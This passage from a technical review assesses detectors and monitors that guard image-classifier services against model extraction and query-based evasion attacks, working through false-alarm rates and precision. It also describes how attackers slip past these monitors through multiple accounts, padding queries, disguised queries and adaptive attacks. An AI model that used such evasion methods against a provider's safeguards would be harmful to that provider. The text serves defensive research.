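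The figures for diffusion models are harder to interpret. Model-Guardian's average detection rate across six models was 97%, but this is the share of 50-image batches that it judged malicious. If a batch counts as malicious when more than half of its images look synthetic, and misses occur at random, a detector that flags 64% of single images would catch 97% of batches.

Without a defense, the best copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 94% accuracy. Model-Guardian reduced the copies to between 11% and 15%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Most of the drop came from closing the attacker's account. The attacks had a budget of 20 million queries, but Model-Guardian closes an account after 50,000 queries if it has flagged more than half of them. Yang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could get around this by using several accounts together.

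An attacker who needs fewer queries could finish before the cut-off. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) searches the images that Stable Diffusion can produce for ones the target classifier is uncertain about. On CIFAR-10, using only labels, its copy agreed with the target classifier on 41.5% of images after 2,000 queries and 68.9% after 10,000, compared with 25.1% and 62.3% for DFME. DFME did slightly better with 100,000 queries, so the advantage of DiMEx is early in the attack, when the provider has seen few of the attacker's queries.

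Before the cut-off, Model-Guardian's only protection is to distort the answers to flagged queries. It adds the same number to every class score and rescales the scores to sum to 1. This leaves the highest-scoring label unchanged, so it doesn't hinder an attacker who trains on labels alone.

Thesia and Suthar say that their queries defeat detectors that look for unnatural images. In their tests, a filter that compares each image with its nearest neighbours reduced the attack's success rate from 84.9% to 68.2%, and PRADA, which examines the distances between queries, reduced it to 61.2%. Neither was trained to recognise synthetic images. Model-Guardian might do much better against DiMEx, because it detected 94% of batches from an early version of Stable Diffusion, the same family of generator that DiMEx uses.

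Thesia and Suthar tested their own defence only against DiMEx, the attack they had designed it to stop. One part of the defence checks whether several smaller classifiers agree with the target classifier on a single image, and it reduced the attack's success rate to 55.4%. A second part, which follows the direction of a user's successive queries, reduced it to 41.2% alone, and the two together reduced it to 21.6%. For language models, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) also evaluates queries in groups, by comparing whole windows of incoming traffic with a reference set of ordinary queries.

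## Whether a detector is usable on live traffic: false alarms and query histories

Attacks are probably rare in the live traffic a provider's detector has to screen. Most of the tests described so far used about as many attack images as ordinary ones, so they don't show how many of a detector's flags would be false alarms in service. Some researchers conclude that a provider should judge each customer's sequence of queries instead of single images.

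### How many flags are right

Suppose a share p of all queries are attacks, and a detector has a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f. Out of N queries, it correctly flags t · p · N attacks and wrongly flags f · (1 − p) · N ordinary images. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is therefore

precision = t · p / ( t · p + f · (1 − p) )

Bosch's AIShield sells trained detectors and has published sample reports on two of them. AIShield's *Defense Analysis* (2024) for an extraction detector gives an accuracy of 100% and rates the detector "Strong". In a simulation described in the same report, with 6,000 attack images and 6,000 ordinary ones, the detector flagged every attack image but also 7.88% of the ordinary ones, or about 473. Its accuracy in the simulation was therefore 96.1%, so the 100% must come from different images or a different threshold.

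If a service receives a million queries a day and one in 1,000 is an attack, the detector flags all 1,000 attacks and 78,721 (7.88%) of the 999,000 ordinary images. Its precision is 1,000 out of 79,721, or about 1.3%.

AIShield's *Defense Analysis* (2024) for an evasion detector describes a simulation with 1,200 images of each kind. The detector flagged 99.92% of the attack images and 0.33% of the ordinary ones. On the same traffic it would flag 999 attacks and 3,297 ordinary images, a precision of about 23%. The results for other shares of attacks are:

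| Share of attacks in traffic | Precision, extraction detector | Precision, evasion detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 75.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 23.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

When a detector flags an image, the odds that the image is an attack are multiplied by t/f, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. This ratio is about 13 for the extraction detector and 300 for the evasion detector. If one query in 1,000 is an attack, the odds before a flag are 1 to 999. A detector that catches every attack would then need a false positive rate of 0.1% or less for at least half of its flags to be right. At a false positive rate of 5%, which many of the papers use, at most 2% of flags would be right.

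These calculations show how to read a vendor's figures. They are not evidence of how well the two detectors work, because neither report identifies the images or the attacks. The evasion detector's false-alarm rate of 0.33% is based on only four wrongly flagged images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.85%, which would put the precision in the example between about 10% and 52%.

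The rate of one attack in 1,000 queries is also an assumption, and it suits evasion better than extraction, because someone copying a model sends queries in bulk. If an attacker sends 100,000 queries on a day with a million ordinary ones, the extraction detector's precision for that day is 56%.

### A test with rare attacks

Xie and colleagues measured the effect directly with SAME, their method that reconstructs each image. Besides AUC, they reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the average precision across all true positive rates. For a detector that guesses, this area equals the share of attacks in the test.

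| Target classifier | Share of attacks | AUC | Area under precision-recall curve | Ordinary images flagged when catching 95% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50% | 0.992 | 99.6% | 3.7% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.989 | 82.8% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.894 | 94.2% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.869 | 50.9% | 61.2% |

On CIFAR-10, AUC barely changed when attacks became rare, but average precision fell from 94% to 51%. That is still far above the 1% expected from guessing, which means some attack images scored higher than nearly all ordinary ones. A provider could catch those with few false alarms by setting a high threshold.

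Catching the remaining attacks causes many more false alarms. To flag 95% of these attacks on CIFAR-10, SAME would have to flag 61% of ordinary images, and only 1.5% of its flags would be right. On MNIST, where the AUC is close to perfect, 20% of its flags would be right.

### Combining weak flags over 50 queries

A weak detector is much more useful if the provider counts its flags for each customer. Suppose a detector flags 40% of an attacker's images and 10% of an honest customer's. If one query in 1,000 is an attack, only 0.4% of the queries it flags are attacks.

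Let the provider wait for 50 queries from a customer and act only if the detector has flagged at least 15 of them. If the detector flags each image with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of exactly k flags is

P(k) = C(50, k) · rᵏ · (1 − r)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k queries out of 50. An attacker averages 20 flags and reaches 15 in 94.6% of cases. An honest customer averages 5 and reaches 15 in only 0.007% of cases. If one customer in 1,000 is an attacker, 93% of the provider's alarms are now right.

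The independence assumption is the weak point, because one customer's pictures tend to resemble each other. A shop with a blurry camera sends blurry pictures every day, so a detector that often flags blurry pictures will flag that shop repeatedly. Suppose the detector flags 60% of the pictures from 2% of honest customers and about 9% of the pictures from the rest. The average is still about 10%, but almost all of the 2% will reach 15 flags, and precision falls from 93% to about 4.5%. Waiting for more queries does not help, because these customers' underlying flag rate is high.

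Attackers can break the assumption too, by mixing ordinary pictures into their queries so that fewer of the 50 look suspicious.

### Looking for near-copies

Even an attack whose individual images are hard to detect, such as Panebianco and colleagues' ECLIPSE, needs long runs of nearly identical images. In 2019 Chen and colleagues built a monitor that looks for these runs without checking whether any single image is adversarial.

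The monitor relies on a trained network E that turns each picture into 256 numbers. Training uses pairs of pictures. If a and a′ are two versions of one picture, such as an original and a slightly rotated copy, and b and c are different pictures, the cost is

‖E(a) − E(a′)‖² + max( 0, m² − ‖E(b) − E(c)‖² )

The first term pulls versions of the same picture together, and the second pushes different pictures apart until the distance between them is at least m. If Chen and colleagues had compared pixels directly, an attacker could easily have made two versions of a picture look far apart, because a small rotation or change in brightness alters nearly every pixel value.

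For each new query, the monitor finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and flags the new query if their average distance from it is too small. Using more earlier queries makes the monitor harder to evade but delays the first possible flag, and Chen and colleagues found little benefit beyond 50.

The query-history monitor was tested on CIFAR-10 against two attacks that need only labels. The Boundary Attack took an average of 14,720 queries to make one adversarial image and set off the monitor 288 times. NES, which estimates gradients from the labels of many nearby images, took 325,200 queries and set it off 6,377 times. Both attacks were flagged about once every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a monitor that needs 50 earlier queries before it can flag one. If the provider closes an account at each flag, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts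 to make a single image.

The monitor is cheap for the provider. Chen and colleagues estimated that storing 100 hours of history for a customer who constantly sends as many queries as Google allows would cost at most $0.14 a month. The monitor stores 256 numbers instead of the picture, which also reduces the privacy risk of keeping customers' queries.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures if a customer sent them all in random order. Even this rate could be too high for a service that closes accounts automatically. At 0.1% per query, a customer who sends 1,000 pictures has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The real chance is probably lower, because a short history contains fewer similar pictures than a training set of 50,000, but they accept that a provider may need a lower rate.

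The monitor cannot detect an image that arrives alone, so it was combined with a classifier hardened against transferred attacks. Hardening cut the success rate of transferred one-step attacks from 73.8% to 14.4%. It also raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%, so honest customers would get more wrong answers.

*Blacklight* (2020) uses image fingerprints instead of a trained network. It rounds pixel values coarsely, cuts the image into short stretches of pixels, and converts each stretch into a code called a hash. Nearly identical images share many hashes, so Blacklight compares a sample of each new image's hashes with those from earlier queries and flags the image if too many match. It compares queries across all accounts, so spreading an attack over several accounts does not hide it. In the paper's tests, Blacklight often detected an attack after a handful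 of queries.

### Harmless pictures that look alike

A security camera sends nearly identical pictures all day, and a monitor that looks only for similarity cannot tell them from an attack. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, measured how serious this is for Blacklight. They prepared 100 sequences of each of four kinds, with 50 queries per sequence. The table gives the number of sequences flagged:

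| Kind of sequence | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | Tuned Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Tuned Blacklight, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 | 53 | 41 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One picture with random noise added | 97 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100 | 96 | 0 | 0 |

With its recommended settings, Blacklight caught every attack but also flagged nearly every camera. When Lee and colleagues then tuned it for overall accuracy, it raised no false alarms but caught only about half of the attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* describes this trade-off as fundamental to monitors that look for similar queries, and notes that researchers usually pick the thresholds by hand.

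Lee and colleagues propose a repair that adds a second check. Their system first groups similar queries, using a looser threshold than Blacklight's. It then examines how the target classifier's score for the original class changes from query to query. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to follow a trend, whereas the scores for a camera's stills should mostly go up and down at random. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the system uses a standard statistical test for such trends to decide whether to raise an alarm.

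In the same test, this system flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 harmless ones on both data sets. This strong result depends on how harmless sequences behave. For example, a car driving slowly towards a camera could produce a steady rise in the score for "car", and Lee and colleagues tested only a few camera feeds.

In a second test, Lee and colleagues hid 50 attack queries among 7,000 ordinary ones, including 2,000 camera stills in random order. They report an average true positive rate of 100% and average false positive rates of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, with a maximum of 9%. These results are harder to interpret because they define the false positive rate in one place as the share of ordinary queries flagged and in another as the share of flags that are wrong. If 6% of the ordinary queries were flagged, there would be 420 false alarms for 50 attack queries, a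 precision of 11%, whereas if 6% of the flags were wrong, precision would be 94%. A provider would need to know which figure is right before using the system.

### Attackers who vary their queries

Chen and colleagues tested their monitor against attackers who knew about it and disguised their queries to look less alike. The most effective disguise worked on 76% of pictures but still set off the monitor an average of 97 times per adversarial image. They estimated that avoiding every flag with a single account would cost an attacker about $1,500 per image at Google's 2019 prices, compared with $20 without the monitor.

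The Blacklight paper also reports strong results against attackers who adapt. In a simulation where an unrealistically capable attacker learned the exact gradient from each query, Blacklight detected all attacks modelled on C&W and 81% of those modelled on PGD.

Later attacks did much better against Blacklight. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, report an attack that Blacklight detected 0% of the time. Lee and colleagues also evaded Blacklight with their own attack. They also tested two versions of an older adaptive attack on 20 ImageNet pictures, and these succeeded against Blacklight on 35% and 55% of the pictures. Neither version succeeded within 50,000 queries against the first stage of Lee and colleagues' own system. On CIFAR-10, neither version succeeded against either defence.

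Like many per-image detectors, Blacklight did well in its inventors' tests and then failed against later attacks. The repaired system has been tested mainly by its inventors, on 20 pictures per data set, so it is too early to say whether it will resist new attacks for longer.

### Watching an account for copying

An attacker can copy a classifier without sending near-copies of one picture, so a monitor needs another signal. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) measures how far each of an account's queries is from its earlier ones. An honest customer's distances tend to follow a bell curve, while JBDA's mix of real and altered pictures produces a different shape. PRADA applies a standard test for a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit is poor.

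In the original experiments, PRADA caught every earlier extraction attack and raised no false alarms. Juuti and colleagues nevertheless called robust detection "still an open problem", and later comparisons support this. An attacker who sends unaltered photographs from a single collection can also produce the bell curve that PRADA treats as benign. *D-ADD* found that PRADA hardly reacted when an attacker copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 pictures.

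*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines a trained per-image detector with a vote over many queries, much as in the worked example. It uses typical training images from each class as anchors, 100 per class for CIFAR-10. The system measures each query's distance from each anchor of its predicted class at five layers of the target classifier. A small trained network turns these 500 distances into a yes-or-no flag, and the system raises an alarm if the share of flagged queries in a batch is above a threshold.

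| Result on CIFAR-10 | PRADA, batches of 500 | FDINet, batches of 50 | FDINet, batches of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBDA batches flagged | 100% | 90% | 91% |
| Knockoff batches flagged | 28% | 80% | 90% |
| DFME batches flagged | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary batches flagged | 36% | 2–4% | 0% |

PRADA flagged ordinary batches more often than Knockoff batches, which is worse than flagging batches at random. With batches of 50, it flagged nothing. FDINet did far better, but its test was fairly easy because on three of the four data sets, including CIFAR-10, its training examples of suspicious images came from the same collection as the Knockoff attacker's images.

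FDINet's thresholds also give some reason to doubt the assumption of independence. Yao and colleagues set each threshold at the average score of ordinary batches plus three standard deviations. If the images in a batch were independent, increasing the batch size from 50 to 500 would shrink the standard deviation by a factor of about three and lower the threshold. Instead, the threshold rose from 0.47 to 0.48 on CIFAR-10 and changed little on the other data sets. Ordinary batches may differ from each other in lasting ways, as the shop with the blurry camera differs from other customers, or Yao and colleagues may have calculated the spread some other way.

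Attackers who know about FDINet can weaken it. When Yao and colleagues adjusted the Knockoff queries to look more typical, FDINet flagged between 32% and 51% of CIFAR-10 batches, down from 80%. They call the decrease slight, which seems to understate it. In another test, the attacker padded 50,000 attack queries with ordinary pictures until FDINet stopped raising alarms, which took between 2.5 and 5.8 times as many queries in total. At Google's 2019 price, the bill would rise from $75 to between about $190 and $440, which would not deter a serious competitor.

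D-ADD, an account-level monitor whose first version appeared in 2025, uses no trained detector and no examples of attacks. It keeps the last 16 or 32 queries from each account and groups them by predicted class. For each class, it compares the average μₐ and covariance Σₐ of the queries' features with the values μᵣ and Σᵣ from the training images:

d = ‖μᵣ − μₐ‖² + tr( Σᵣ + Σₐ − 2(ΣᵣΣₐ)^½ )

The first term measures how far the centre of the queries has moved, and the second how differently they are spread. D-ADD adds up the distances, giving more weight to classes with more queries, and raises an alarm if the total is too large.

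One test especially relevant to live traffic used honest customers whose pictures differ from the training data. These customers sent a CIFAR-10 classifier pictures of the same kinds of object from STL-10, which differs in image quality, while the attacker sent CIFAR-100 pictures. At a false positive rate of 5%, D-ADD caught about 94% of the attack windows, compared with about 42% for a detector that used only the top score of each image. Honest customers who sent only three kinds of object did not worsen D-ADD's performance, because it compares each class separately.

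Padding worked less well against D-ADD than against FDINet. When an attacker mixed 5,000 genuine CIFAR-10 pictures with other queries, the copy reached only 27% accuracy under D-ADD. A copy trained on the answers to the 5,000 genuine pictures alone reached 70%, so the extra queries made the copy less accurate. However, D-ADD assumes that attackers have few genuine pictures.

### Several accounts

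Chen and colleagues' monitor, PRADA and D-ADD all keep a separate history for each account, so an attacker can try to evade them by spreading queries over many accounts. Xie and colleagues give this as a reason to judge each image alone, since a per-image detector works the same way however many accounts the attacker has.

If the monitor needs only a short history, an attacker gains little from opening a new account, because it allows only a few queries before the monitor can classify the account. D-ADD's CIFAR-10 test used 50,000 Knockoff queries. If each account got 16 of them through, the attacker would need about 3,100 accounts. Providers can make that expensive by asking for a credit card or phone number.

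Yao and colleagues try to identify accounts that work together by comparing FDINet's distances for two suspicious accounts. They treat the accounts as partners if a statistical test finds no difference between the distances. On a simulated platform with 100 customers, of whom between 2 and 20 were working together, the method was right more than 91% of the time. But each account had sent 50,000 queries by then, as many as an entire attack in their other experiments, so the method can help a provider investigate afterwards but comes too late to stop the copying.

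### Choosing a response to a flag

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the provider does next. Refusing to answer is the simplest response, but it leaves an honest customer without a result. It also gives an attacker information. Chen and colleagues calculated how much an attacker could learn about their monitor's network from a closed account. If the provider closes accounts at once, the attacker's best strategy yields about 5.6 bits per account. If it waits until the number of queries reaches the next power of two, the attacker gets at most 4.4 bits. But the delay also lets the attacker keep querying after detection, and could halve the number of accounts needed.

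Xie and colleagues tested a milder response in which the customer's computer must solve a puzzle before it receives an answer, with harder puzzles for higher suspicion scores. An honest customer who sets off the detector waits longer but still gets the right answer, while someone who sends 100,000 suspicious queries must do a great deal of computing.

Sending flagged images to a person works well against evasion if there are few enough. The reviewer can label the picture correctly without deciding whether it is an attack. At ten seconds per image, the evasion detector in the AIShield example would create about 12 hours of review a day for a service with a million queries a day, and the extraction detector would create about 220 hours. Review is also of little use against extraction, because the attacker wants correct labels.

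The provider can also return false answers, as D-ADD does by sending random labels to any account it flags as malicious. This reduced the accuracy of Knockoff copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 87% to 12%, close to guessing, with no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary test pictures. However, those pictures came from the same source as the training data. At the 5% false positive rate from the STL-10 test, random labels would reduce accuracy for honest customers by about 4 points. Those customers could not tell which answers were false, which would be dangerous for a service that grades retina scans.

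Changing only the scores is safer, because the customer still gets the right label. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) proposed misleading scores as an alternative to withholding them. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen et al., 2022) adjusts scores to mislead evasion attacks that depend on them. A CIFAR-10 classifier protected this way kept 80.6% accuracy under 2,500 queries of Square Attack, compared with 67.4% for the best earlier defence, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall. A provider can apply such changes to every answer, so it needs no detector and has no false alarms. But the changes do not affect an attacker who uses only the top label.
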